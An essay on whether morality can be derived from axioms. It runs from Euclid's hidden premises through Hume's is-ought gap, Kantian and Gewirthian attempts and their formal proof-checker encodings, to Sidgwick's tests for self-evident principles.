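# Whether human values can be derived from first principles, and what is lost when they cannot

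## What it means to derive values from axioms

Moral philosophers disagree about whether anyone can derive human values from first principles. Some think that someone could recover everything worth keeping in ordinary morality, and discard the rest, by reasoning carefully from a few explicit statements. Others think that ethics consists of judgements people get from evolution, upbringing, custom and experience, and that no short list of principles captures them. The dispute bears on what to do when a seemingly undeniable principle leads to a conclusion that seems monstrous, and on whether the age of a custom is ever a reason to keep it.

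An axiom, or first principle, is a statement that someone accepts without deriving it from others and uses to derive further statements. A derivation is a chain of statements, each of which follows logically from the axioms or from earlier steps. This means there is no possible situation in which the axioms are true and the conclusion is false. Proofs in geometry are the classic example.

### A few lines of Euclid

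Euclid wrote the *Elements*, a Greek textbook of geometry, around 300 BC. Its first book contains 23 definitions, five postulates, five "common notions" and 48 propositions, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Definitions, Postulates, Axioms and Propositions of Euclid's Elements, Book I*. The postulates and common notions are the axioms. The third postulate, in Thomas L. Heath's translation, allows one to "describe a circle with any centre and distance". The first common notion is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

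The first proposition shows how to build a triangle with three equal sides on a given line AB. Draw a circle centred on A that passes through B, and another centred on B that passes through A. The third postulate permits both. Let C be a point where the circles cross, and join it to A and B, which the first postulate permits. AC equals AB because both are radii of the first circle, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the second. So AC and BC equal each other by the first common notion, and all three sides are equal.

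The proof assumes that the circles cross, but as the commentary in Clark University's *Proposition 1* points out, none of Euclid's postulates guarantees this, and there are models of geometry in which they don't. For example, Euclid's stated postulates allow a plane containing only those points whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. If A is at (0, 0) and B is at (1, 0), C would have to sit at a height of √3/2, which is not a fraction, so the plane has no point where C should be. Zeno of Sidon, an Epicurean of the early first century BC, found a different problem. AC and BC might meet before they reach C and run on together, in which case the triangle they enclose would have only two equal sides. Most readers never notice either problem because the diagram supplies the missing premises by showing two circles crossing and two lines meeting once. In ethics, shared habit can supply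 missing premises in the same way.

Three demands on a set of axioms matter here. They must be consistent, meaning they never yield both a statement and its denial. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent moral system would support any act and also the duty to refrain from it. They should also be independent, meaning no axiom follows from the rest. Independence matters least, since a redundant axiom does no harm, but it shows people what they have committed to. To prove that an axiom is independent, one describes a situation in which the others hold and it fails. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this for Euclid's fifth postulate after some two thousand years of attempts to derive it from the other four, and the plane full of gaps does it for the claim that the circles cross. Finally, the axioms need enough content to settle cases, which "Be good"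 lacks even though it is consistent.

Adding axioms to a moral system settles more cases but also creates more chances of contradiction, so anyone building one has to trade completeness against consistency. Even a system that meets every demand may be worthless. The single axiom "no act is wrong" is consistent, independent because there are no other axioms, and settles every case, but there is no reason to believe it.

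### Geometry as a model for ethics

Seventeenth-century philosophers had good reason to envy Euclid, because geometers agreed with one another and moralists did not. Baruch Spinoza's *Ethics*, published in 1677 and subtitled "Demonstrated in Geometric Order", adopts Euclid's method, using definitions, axioms, postulates and theorems across five parts that run from God to human freedom. In the preface to the third part, on the emotions, Spinoza proposes to treat human actions and appetites as if they were lines, planes and bodies. Spinoza holds that hatred and envy have causes and properties like anything else in nature, and that we understand them by working these out. Valid proofs would show only that the theorems follow from their starting points, and those can be disputed. For example, an opening definition takes substance to be "that which exists in itself, and is conceived through itself".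 A reader who doubts this definition, which is much easier to doubt than a rule for drawing circles, has no reason to accept the theorems that depend on it.

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, first published in 1690, John Locke wrote that "from self-evident propositions, by necessary consequences" one might work out the measures of right and wrong as incontestably as anything in mathematics. The reasoning would start from the ideas of a supreme being who made us and of ourselves as rational creatures. According to Philosophy Pages' *A Guide to Locke's Essay*, Locke held that a truth is demonstrable when the mind can perceive the intermediate links between one idea and another. His best-known example is "Where there is no property there is no injustice". Property is a right to something and injustice is the violation of that right, so where there is no property there is nothing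 to violate.

This is certain because of what the words mean, but it does not establish that anyone owns anything or ought to respect what others own. Locke partly concedes the point in a later passage, where he writes that if a man calls it "justice" to take from others what they have honestly earned, everything true of the act under its old name stays true under the new one. The demonstration therefore concerns how ideas relate to one another, and a person could follow every step of it and still ask whether to steal.

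Locke also tried to explain why moralists lagged behind geometers. He said that moral ideas cannot be drawn as a triangle can, and that they are more complicated, so people using the same word often have slightly different ideas in mind, like someone reasoning about a seven-sided figure after leaving out an angle. His remedy was to fix definitions and keep to them. That would help with ambiguity but would not supply a missing premise, and Euclid's crossing circles suggest that a good diagram can hide the fact that a premise is missing.

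Locke never published the demonstration. Boeker's *Locke and William Molyneux* describes how Molyneux, a Dublin scientist and politician, asked for a treatise on morals in his first letter to Locke in 1692 and kept asking. Locke finally declined in April 1696, citing his age and poor health and adding that the Gospel contains so perfect an ethics "that reason may be excused from that enquiry". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Moral Philosophy*, the philosopher Catharine Trotter Cockburn made a similar plea in print in 1702, also without success. Boeker suspects that Locke had found the task harder than expected. That seems likely, but the fact that Locke didn't write the treatise is weak evidence that nobody could.

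### Origin, justification and short description

Locke also attributed the slow progress of moral science to people's tendency to "espouse the well-endowed opinions in fashion" and only afterwards look for arguments to defend them. This description of how people behave is hard to dispute, but it is incomplete as a criticism of their opinions, because a fashionable opinion may be true and an argument found afterwards may be sound.

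People arguing about the foundations of ethics often conflate three questions, though answering one does not settle the others: where a person's values came from; what, if anything, justifies them; and whether a few rules would generate the same judgements the person makes case by case.

A child can learn by chanting, without a proof, that seven eights are fifty-six, even though a proof exists and a short rule generates the entire multiplication table. Values could be like this. Someone who keeps promises because their parents insisted on it may be following a rule that could also be soundly derived.

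The answers can also differ in other ways. "Do whatever the commander orders" might reproduce every judgement of a loyal soldier in five words, but it would justify none of them. If morality consisted of forty separate duties, each well founded but with nothing in common, it would have a justification but no short description. Someone who reasons impeccably from the axiom that only their own family matters has derived their values, but the derivation gives those values no more support than the axiom had. A simple cause can also have complex effects. The principle of natural selection can be stated in a sentence, but the bodies it has produced are not simple, and the same may be true of moral feelings.

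The questions do bear on each other once someone adds a further premise. If a belief's cause has nothing to do with its truth, and the believer has no other support for it, then learning the cause is a reason to doubt the belief. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It depends on the premise that the cause is unrelated to the truth, which a history of the belief does not establish. Showing that loyalty evolved is therefore not enough to show that it is unjustified. Similarly, a neat formula may fit most people's judgements without being the reason those judgements are right.

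### Hume's gap

Locke's proposed foundations had a second problem, which David Hume made famous in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume noticed that moral writers would begin with statements about God's existence or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then switch without warning to "ought" and "ought not". Because "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume wanted a reason for introducing it. Locke's starting point, "God made us", implies nothing about obedience without a further premise such as "creatures ought to obey their maker", which is already a moral principle.

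Philosophers now use "Hume's law" for the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, meaning one about what ought to be or what anyone may do. Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022) proves a version of it by treating it as one of a family of similar theses. Russell borrows an example from David Lewis in which two gods live on different mountains and know every fact that can be stated without words like "I" and "here". Neither can deduce "I live on the tallest mountain", because that sentence is true for one god and false for the other, so it cannot follow from the facts they both know. Similarly, the truth of an "ought" sentence can change when the norms vary and the descriptive facts stay fixed.

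Hume's law needs qualifications. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, "Anna cannot pay" entails "it is not the case that Anna ought to pay", which seems to take us from a fact to a norm. Russell builds an exception into the theorem to cover such cases. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, goes further and argues that the law, as people usually state it, is false because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory".

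The logician Arthur Prior found a cleverer objection to Hume's law in 1960. "The bridge is open" entails that either the bridge is open or Anna ought to pay. If that either-or sentence counts as moral, a moral conclusion follows from a plain fact. If it doesn't, then it and the fact that the bridge is closed are two non-moral premises that together entail "Anna ought to pay". Brown's *Two Versions of Hume's Law* distinguishes two readings of the law and accepts that Prior's argument refutes the one that requires only that each premise be descriptive on its own. Russell lists both Prior and Elizabeth Anscombe among the law's defenders and also among its critics.

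None of this does much to help someone hoping to build a morality out of facts. The first exception only cancels duties, the second makes obligatory what was going to happen anyway, and Prior's argument yields either a conclusion that guides nobody or a premise that already contains an "ought". So a derivation of any substantial duty must either openly include at least one evaluative axiom or argue for a bridge, a principle connecting some kind of fact to some kind of duty. The derivation then depends on the argument for that bridge. Calling the bridge a definition ("good" simply means "pleasant") doesn't avoid this, since anyone may ask why they should care about goodness so defined. Hume's law limits what logic can do unaided, but it leaves open whether people can know that an evaluative axiom is true.

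### A promise and a rescue

Suppose someone grants two evaluative axioms that nearly everyone accepts in some form. Nadia has promised to drive her brother to a job interview. As she leaves, she finds a neighbour collapsed on the stairs, and nobody else is around.

1. A person who has promised to do something ought to do it. (Axiom)
2. A person who can help someone in danger ought to help. (Axiom)
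3. Nadia has promised to drive her brother. (Fact)
4. The neighbour is in danger, and Nadia can help only by staying. (Fact)
5. Nadia ought to drive her brother. (From 1 and 3)
6. Nadia ought to stay. (From 2 and 4)
7. Nadia cannot do both. (Fact)

Lines 5 and 6 each combine a conditional duty with a fact to obtain an actual duty. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) calls this step factual detachment, a term from deontic logic, the logic of obligation. It distinguishes this from deontic detachment, which starts from the claim that the condition ought to hold instead of the fact that it does. Some logicians doubt that norms can stand in logical relations, because they think a norm is neither true nor false. Others have replied that some inferences between commands are as hard to reject as any ordinary syllogism. "Keep all your promises; this is one of them; so keep it" seems to be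 an example.

The seven lines are consistent until we add two principles that many people find obvious: that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that "ought" implies "can". Nadia then ought to do both, but because she cannot, it is also not the case that she ought to. Giving up either principle restores consistency but leaves Nadia with two duties and no idea which to perform. One could instead weaken the axioms so that each describes a prima facie duty, which the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross understood as one that counts in favour of an act but that another duty can outweigh. This removes the contradiction, but Nadia still cannot work out what to do, because nothing in the weakened axioms determines which duty outweighs the other.

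She needs a third premise, for instance:

8. When keeping a promise would mean leaving someone in serious danger, helping comes first.

With the axioms weakened and line 8 added, it follows that Nadia ought, all things considered, to stay. She could not have derived line 8 from the first two axioms, and the proof works like the one about the circles. Someone with a fierce code of honour could agree with Nadia about every fact and accept that promises and dangers both count, yet rank a person's word above everything else. That code is consistent, and although it is repellent, nothing in the first two axioms makes it so. Since those axioms are compatible with either ranking, they entail neither.

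More facts will not close the gap. Even if the neighbour could die while the brother would only lose a job, Nadia needs a principle such as "prevent the greater harm" to draw a conclusion from this. That principle is more general than line 8, but it looks less plausible in some of the other cases it covers. For example, it would have her break a promise whenever a stranger stood to lose slightly more than her brother did. Line 8 is too narrow. If the drive were to a hospital and the brother were the one in serious danger, line 8 would not settle the matter, and she would need another premise.

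Deriving the verdict from a principle is also odd, because most people see at once that Nadia should stay, and are surer of that than of any principle that would prove it. Perhaps the verdict is evidence for the principle rather than a conclusion drawn from it.

Five views differ over where the missing premise comes from, or whether to look for one. The most ambitious derives morality from principles that, it claims, anyone who acts already relies on and cannot deny without contradiction. A second view rests ethics on a few self-evident principles, which a person can justifiably believe just by understanding them, though perhaps only after careful reflection. Ross and other pluralists hold that there are many basic duties and no formula for ranking them, and the closely related particularists doubt that sound moral judgement depends on true general principles at all. Edmund Burke and his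 successors defend prejudice, meaning judgements inherited from earlier generations and held before reflection, as a store of experience that no single reasoner could replace. The last view revises principles and particular judgements in the light of each other until they agree, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium, and gives neither the final say.

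## Deriving morality from what every agent must accept

Someone who doesn't care about strangers can reject an axiom about rescuing them, so Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century and the American philosopher Alan Gewirth in the twentieth looked for a starting point that nobody who acts can reject. If either succeeded, wrongdoers are making a mistake in reasoning, whatever they care about and however they grew up.

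### Kant's universal-law test

According to Kant's Formula of Universal Law, people should act only on maxims that they can at the same time will to be universal laws. A maxim is the principle someone acts on, in the form "I will do this action for this purpose". To test a maxim, a person imagines a world in which everyone with the same purpose acts in the same way, and checks whether they can will that world and still will their own maxim in it without contradiction. It doesn't matter whether they would like living there. It also doesn't matter whether ordinary people think this way, because Kant's claim is about what reason requires.

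Kant's best-known case is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. If everyone in need did this, Kant writes, nobody would believe such promises, and people would "laugh at any such assertion as vain pretense". It is less clear what kind of contradiction this is. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, compares three readings and finds support for each in Kant's language.

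On the logical reading, the imagined world is inconceivable. The practice of promising would have died out, so the man is trying to imagine a world in which everybody makes a certain kind of promise and there are no such promises. This reading works for actions that depend on a convention, but it fails for violence. Korsgaard considers a mother who kills babies that cry at night more than average so she can get enough sleep. Killing doesn't depend on any convention, so it would remain possible however many people did it, and a world in which everyone did it is conceivable, though horrible.

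On the teleological reading, instincts and types of action have natural purposes, and a maxim fails if its universal adoption would conflict with those purposes. Kant uses this reasoning against suicide out of self-love, which he says turns an instinct for preserving life against life. Korsgaard objects that someone who wants to die has no reason to care whether the instinct works properly.

Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which an immoral maxim would defeat its own purpose if everyone adopted it. A man who borrows money on a false promise succeeds only because promises are normally honest and people therefore believe them. If everyone made false promises to get money, no one would believe his. So he wills both that his promise will get him the money and a world in which it won't. For Kant, willing an end differs from wishing for it, because a person who wills something regards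 themselves as its cause and so already intends to use the available means. This idea of a contradiction has no moral content, which matters because an argument that assumed rational people were decent would be circular.

The practical reading also deals with Hegel's objection that a world without promises or deposits contains no contradiction. That is true, but the liar needs the institution of promising because he is about to use it. F. H. Bradley objected that "help the poor" must also fail the test, since if everyone obeyed it there would be no poor left to help. Korsgaard answers that the purpose of helping is to relieve poverty, which a world without poverty achieves.

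Even so, the test permits some terrible maxims. Korsgaard concedes that killing for revenge still works when everyone does it, so it involves no contradiction on the practical reading. She also concedes that Kant's theory is least plausible where other people have already introduced evil, as when a murderer asks where the victim is hiding. Harmless maxims can fail the test as well. If everyone left for work at six to avoid the traffic, the roads would be full at six and the plan wouldn't work. Korsgaard thinks that actions which work only because they are exceptional tend to be unfair or dishonest, but leaving early to avoid traffic is neither.

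### Karli's false promise

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, turns the practical reading into a system of formal logic called FULL, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. Four of its rules do most of the work here:

- Someone who wills something does not will its opposite.
- Someone who wills something also wills whatever follows from it.
- Someone who acts on a maxim takes the action to be a cause of the purpose.
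- A maxim is permissible if and only if a person can will both it and its universal form without contradiction.

Karli wants to travel and has no money. Her maxim is "I will make a false promise to repay Jan in order to have money to travel". To universalise it, Olson replaces the names with variables:

∀a (a wills to have travel money → ∃b (a makes a false promise to b))

In English, everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The derivation also needs three background facts.

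- **B1.** Someone other than Karli wants travel money.
- **B2.** A promise to repay gets a person travel money only if the lender believes it.
- **B3.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

It then runs as follows.

1. Karli wills the universal law. Given B1, it follows that somebody makes a false promise, so she wills that as well.
2. Given B3, she wills that nobody believes promises to repay.
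3. Given B2, she wills that her promise to Jan is not a means of getting the money.
4. She also wills her own maxim, so she wills that her promise to Jan is a means of getting the money.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible. None of the background facts mentions right or wrong.

B3 is false as it stands, since people lie about repaying loans every day and others go on lending. It also makes the universal law unnecessary to the argument. Karli's own lie is a false promise, so by B3 it alone destroys everyone's belief, and the contradiction follows from her maxim alone. If anyone has ever made a false promise, B2 and B3 imply that no promise to repay ever gets anyone travel money, and by the same steps even an honest promise made for that purpose is impermissible. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as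 "few" and "most". If belief collapsed only when most borrowers lied, the argument would need the universal law again, but B1 would have to become a claim about how many people want travel money.

Olson also proves that Karli may not murder Jan, a rival candidate, to get a job and keep it securely. The proof assumes that somebody else wants the job ahead of Karli. In the universalised world that person murders her, so she doesn't keep the job. Olson defends the assumption by arguing that Karli can never be certain she has no other competitors. But the proof fails if she has none, and it is hard to believe that the wrongness of killing Jan depends on who else applied. An advantage of including purposes in maxims is that FULL permits a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save the patient's life, without a special exception to a rule against harm, because the cutting still works if every surgeon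 does it.

A third proof concerns Karli, who never helps others so that she has time for leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without some help. If everyone who wanted leisure refused to help, nobody would help Karli and she would die, but a person must be alive to will anything. Kant called this kind of conflict a contradiction in the will. The universal law defeats something that any will requires, rather than the purpose in the maxim.

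The proof also implies that Karli must help someone for the sake of leisure, an awkward result for a system meant to capture doing the right thing for the right reason. This follows from Olson's definition of obligation, under which doing something for a purpose is obligatory when refraining from it for the same purpose is impermissible. The definition negates the act but keeps the purpose. The problem is worse if helping people does not produce leisure. Karli then can't act on the maxim "help someone in order to have leisure" without contradicting herself about what causes what, so the rules make that maxim both obligatory and impermissible. The proof supports only the conclusion that she may not refuse all help to others for the sake of leisure.

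All these verdicts depend on how we describe the act. Olson points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" truly describes Jan's murder, and that the maxim may pass the test under this description. FULL does not determine which description is right, and Olson accepts that choosing one probably still takes moral judgement. The same problem arises with the commuter. "Leave at six to avoid the traffic" fails, but "travel when the roads are quiet" may pass, and it is tempting to choose the second description because we already know the commuter has done nothing wrong.

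### Why anyone must universalise

Karli can lie to Jan without contradicting herself, and Korsgaard says explicitly that Kant never claimed immoral conduct was contradictory. The contradiction is supposed to appear when the liar also wills the universal law, so the argument needs a reason why she must will that law. FULL doesn't provide one, because Olson adopts Kant's formula as a moral axiom. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) likewise adds the formula as an axiom to an existing logic of obligation. Both assume Kant's principle in order to derive verdicts from it, so neither derives the principle itself.

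Korsgaard replies that reasons are general in the way that causes are. If one event is sufficient to produce another, it must always do so. Similarly, if wanting money were a sufficient reason to make a false promise, it would have to be sufficient for everyone who wants money. But if everyone who wanted money made false promises, those promises would no longer get them money, so wanting money is not a sufficient reason. A free and rational being has to act on its own conception of a law, and a reason that fails when generalised can't be a law.

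I think the liar can accept that reasons are general and still decline the test.

Someone who lies because she needs money can admit that others in her position have as good a reason to lie as she does, and still hope they don't act on it, just as a chess player can see her opponent's best move and hope he misses it. She might also say that her reason depends on most people being honest. "Lie when you need money and most people are honest" applies to everyone, and it never recommends lying when most people are liars. Olson leaves such conditions out of maxims because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want, but leaving them out needs its own justification. Korsgaard grants that the full defence has to come from Kant's account of autonomy. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* argues that two of her main arguments for such a foundation fail, but leaves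 open whether another could succeed.

### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth tried to reach a moral principle without assuming one. The argument first appeared in *Reason and Morality* (1978), and every line of it is something that an agent must accept from their own point of view:

1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. Whatever my purpose, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it.
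4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, so other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
7. Every other agent can give the same reason, so every agent has the same right.

"Good" in line 2 means only "worth achieving". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains, a burglar regards a burglary as good in this sense. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice. Well-being starts with life, health and food, followed by protection from setbacks such as theft and broken promises, and then by things that extend what a person can do, such as education and income.

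The conclusion is the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect the "generic rights of your recipients as well as of yourself". Recipients are the people an action affects, and generic rights are rights to freedom and well-being. Agents must refrain from interfering with these rights, and must also help others when they can do so without comparable loss to themselves. When rights conflict, the right most needed for action takes priority, so saving a drowning child comes before keeping one's clothes dry. This would give Nadia the premise she lacked, because her neighbour's ability to act depends more on staying alive than her brother's depends on a lift to an interview.

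Gewirth hoped to avoid Hume's gap by starting from the agent's own evaluations instead of plain facts. The argument would show only that every rational agent must accept that all agents have these rights, not that all agents have them. Gewirth thought this was enough because he believed people ought to do whatever they are rationally justified in thinking they ought to do.

Most of the controversy concerns line 5. Gewirth defends it in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* by supposing that an agent denies having the right. The agent must then deny that others ought to leave the agent's freedom and well-being alone. It follows that others may interfere, and therefore that the agent may be without freedom and well-being. But this contradicts "I must have freedom and well-being", which the agent has already accepted.

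### Gewirth's argument in a proof checker

Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018) and added a stronger version in April 2019. According to *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), they aimed to show that computers can handle an ambitious ethical theory, not to defend Gewirth.

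They proved that two statements are true from every agent's standpoint. The weaker is "I have a right to my freedom and well-being", and the stronger is "every agent has a right to freedom and well-being". An ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. The axioms are consistent, because a second program found a situation, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which they are all true.

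To make the argument valid, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- **Goodness.** If something is possible, it ought to be the case on the condition that it is necessarily good for an agent. "Necessarily" means roughly "by definition", so that the statement is true from every standpoint.
- **Ought implies ought to can.** If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
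- **Interference.** Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it cannot come about.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also assumed that being an agent is essential to every agent. Their formal proof first establishes that freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me. By the goodness premise, I ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for me to have them, so it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with my having them, which is how they define my having a right to them.

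Gewirth's critics dispute the step from "necessary good for me" to an obligation, and that step is now an axiom. The commented source file, *GewirthArgument*, describes it as "the weakest implicit premise we could come up with so far". The obligation it yields has the form "it ought to be that I have freedom and well-being", which is not addressed to me in particular, and the definition of a right uses the same "ought" to restrict everyone else. An egoist will agree that she has reason to protect her own freedom, but she need not agree that others ought to protect it. The axiom also covers every individual from every standpoint. *GewirthArgument* presents the step from "I" to everyone as purely logical, and no later line adds a moral principle, but only because the axiom was general from the start.

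The goodness axiom also has a technical problem. In this logic, something can be obligatory on a condition only if both can be true together. If a thing is necessarily good for someone in one possible world, it is necessarily good for them in all. The axiom therefore implies that everything possible is good for everyone. The published proof uses this consequence, and after line 3 it never relies on the assumption that I act for a purpose. The same reasoning would give rights to an individual that couldn't act. It would also show that I ought to lack freedom and well-being, since lacking them is possible too. The consistency check doesn't reveal this problem because the logic allows conflicting obligations.

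The problem can be fixed fairly simply by replacing the axiom with the claim that whatever is necessarily good for an agent, and might or might not be the case, ought to be the case. The theorem then follows from the fact that the agent has purposes, as Gewirth intended. But the new axiom is an even plainer statement of what the egoist rejects.

The interference premise is also doubtful because it implies that if someone can't recover from an illness, some agent must be interfering with their recovery, even if nobody caused the illness or could cure it.

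The proof checker therefore shows that the conclusion follows from a particular list of axioms, but not that the axioms are true or that they express what Gewirth meant. *Safety without alignment* (2023) describes the formalisation favourably and argues that, if Gewirth's argument succeeds, its principle binds any human or artificial general intelligence. Whether the argument succeeds is as uncertain as before. The exercise was still useful because the program could not fill in a missing premise from habit, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to write it down. Removing the diagram from Euclid's first proposition helps for the same reason.

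### Zeke and the freedom to worship Baal

The formalisation also takes line 3 as an axiom and treats freedom and well-being as a single package that every agent needs for every purpose. Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, tests this with an imagined agent, Zeke, whose only purpose is to glorify the god Baal. Zeke must value being free to worship Baal, but he need not value being free to worship a rival god, Marduk, which he considers an abomination.

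Gewirth's side replies that freedom is general, so if Zeke values religious freedom for his own worship, he values it for other worship too. Regan answers that many legal systems have allowed one religion and banned another, so the two freedoms are clearly separable. Gewirth could also point out that Zeke would claim the freedom to worship Marduk if he followed Marduk. Zeke can agree, and add that he would then be mistaken. Regan says Gewirth's argument confuses two claims. Whatever purposes people have, they regard those purposes as good, but it doesn't follow that they must think "my purposes would be good whatever they were".

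The objection applies to ordinary people as well as fanatics. A pianist who thinks video games are a waste of life can value the freedom to make music without valuing the freedom to play video games. Most people have a good reason to want broad freedom, since they don't know what they will want in ten years. But Zeke might welcome a compulsion that stopped him from ever changing his mind, and Gewirth's argument has to work for every agent.

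Not every purpose requires even life. Regan describes Joan, who wants to be dead. She has to be alive to act on that wish, but if she weren't alive, she would already have what she wanted.

### Whether an amoralist contradicts herself

Even if Zeke's case has an answer and every agent must regard the same broad freedom and well-being as necessary goods, an amoralist, who recognises no moral claims, may still refuse to move from line 4 to line 5. The philosopher Martin Golding argued that she neither asserts nor denies that she has rights, because she doesn't use the concept. Gewirth's contradiction arises only if she denies having rights and so accepts that others may interfere. Golding also doubted that there was any contradiction, because "I must have freedom" expresses a need, whereas "others may take it" gives a moral permission.

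Gewirth agrees that the point about silence would be conclusive if an agent could do without words like "ought", but argues that no agent can. If something threatens her life and only one action will save her, she must accept "I ought to do it". She must then accept "I ought to be free to do it" and, given what "free" means, that other people ought not to stop her. These claims are prudential, meaning that they rest on her own purposes, and so are the "must" and the "may" in the original argument. So she has to claim a right before she accepts any moral claim.

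When an agent says "I ought to be free to do it", she could mean that her plan will fail if anyone stops her. She will accept that, but it doesn't imply that anyone has a duty to let her act. A burglar's plan may fail if the householder wakes up, but the burglar doesn't conclude that the householder has a duty to stay asleep. She could also mean that other people have a reason not to interfere. Gewirth needs this second meaning to reach a right, but the agent's needs alone don't show that others have such a reason. Her needs do differ from the burglar's, because he can give up burglary, while nobody can stop needing the conditions of action and remain an agent. But the fact that she can't escape the need doesn't give anyone else a reason to stand aside.

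Gewirth also observes that people can claim rights against those who will never acknowledge those rights, as slaves did against their masters. This answers Golding's suggestion that rights depend on mutual agreement. But slaves who claimed freedom were saying that their masters wronged them, and the amoralist makes no such complaint. She can consistently want to be left alone, and fight to be left alone, without thinking that anyone who attacks her has violated a duty.

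Even if the amoralist did claim a prudential right, she might not have to grant one to anyone else. Andrew Chitty objected that the claim is relative to the agent who makes it, because it rests on her own interests. Beyleveld and Bos (2009), in *The Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth's Argument*, reply that agents rely on prudence here only because they must reason from ends to means, and that logic takes priority over prudence. They conclude that an agent must extend the rights to others whether or not doing so serves her interests. But logic requires her to generalize only the claim she made. If she claimed "my purposes give me reason to want others to leave me alone", she must accept that everyone's purposes give them such a reason, but she can accept this and still refuse to leave anyone alone.

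Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, defends line 5 more inventively, using two agents, Albert and Brenda. If Albert happens to be completely impartial and treats Brenda's need for freedom and well-being as if it were his own, he must grant that she has a right to them. But he has only applied to her need the attitude he necessarily has towards his own. Beyleveld infers that this attitude must already have amounted to claiming a right, and considers this a refutation of all scepticism about the step.

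The inference doesn't seem to work. Albert thinks that he ought to protect his own need. When he takes the same attitude to Brenda's need, he concludes that he ought to protect hers too, which gives Brenda a claim on him. Albert would have a claim on Brenda only if she were also impartial, and nothing in Albert's needs makes her so.

Beyleveld draws a more modest conclusion that is much harder to reject. Anyone who accepts the argument up to line 4, and who also believes that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights proclaims, must accept Gewirth's principle. This is a substantial result because many people profess that belief. However, the argument now assumes equality as a separate axiom. A person can reject that axiom and still be an agent, so its defenders need some other reason to think it true.

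## Deriving morality from a few self-evident principles

Someone who rejects human equality may be consistent and still wrong. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a few moral principles are as self-evident as the axioms of arithmetic.

Sidgwick's interest in the question came partly from a practical problem. Fellows of Trinity College, Cambridge, had to subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles of the Church of England, which include belief in the virgin birth (Skelton, 2025, *Sidgwick's Ethics*). By 1869 Sidgwick no longer accepted all of them. Keeping the post seemed dishonest, but he thought colleges gained from having intelligent doubters as fellows, and ordinary moral rules didn't settle the matter. He resigned after deciding that the harm of the dishonesty would outweigh the good that people like him did, and later said that much of his moral philosophy came out of this struggle.

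### Four tests for an axiom

Sidgwick (1907), in *Methods of Ethics*, a book that first appeared in 1874, sets four tests for a proposition that seems self-evident:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other propositions that seem self-evident.
4. Nobody whose judgement is equally trustworthy denies it.

The second test is meant to catch feelings and habits that people mistake for insight. Sidgwick compares morality with etiquette. Well-brought-up people often see what is polite as quickly and clearly as they see what is right, and feel no need for a further reason, yet on reflection they agree that custom is the final authority on manners. We can easily spot similar conventions in other people's morals, so there are probably some in our own.

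The fourth test rests on the idea that truth is the same for everyone. If two people disagree, at least one of them is mistaken, and each should lose confidence in their own view unless they have some reason to think the other person is the one who is wrong. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, points out that disagreement counts against an axiom but agreement adds no evidence for it. The tests protect against error in a fallible faculty, but a principle could pass all four and still be false.

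Sidgwick argues in *The establishment of ethical first principles* (1879) that a person may need some reasoning to recognize a self-evident principle, even though the principle needs no proof. A proposition can be knowable without reference to any other and still be far from what that person currently believes.

### Why the duty to keep promises fails

Sidgwick applied the tests to the rules of ordinary morality, and promise-keeping looked like the best candidate. His objection went beyond the rule's need for a definition. Most people can't define a circle as a figure whose edge is everywhere the same distance from its centre, but they accept the definition once someone explains it. Similarly, nearly everyone will accept on reflection that a promise binds only in the sense both parties understood, that the person who received it can cancel it, and that it can't override an earlier obligation.

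People disagree about other qualifications to the duty to keep promises. Suppose a man promises to lend his sister £5,000 to start a business, then learns that the business is bound to fail, but she still wants the money. Some conscientious people would say that he must lend it, and others that he shouldn't, because keeping the promise would hurt the person he made it to. They also disagree about whether a promise is binding if it was obtained by a false statement or a threat, if circumstances have changed since it was made, or if keeping it would now harm the promiser far more than it would benefit the other person. Sidgwick thinks a majority might agree on some of these questions, but he doesn't expect a clear consensus.

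People generally accept "people ought to keep their promises" only while it stays vague, and a vague principle fails the first test. A version precise enough to pass needs many exceptions, and then it no longer seems self-evident and many people reject it. Truth-telling does worse, because many people see nothing clearly wrong with lying to a robber, or to a sick person whom the truth would harm.

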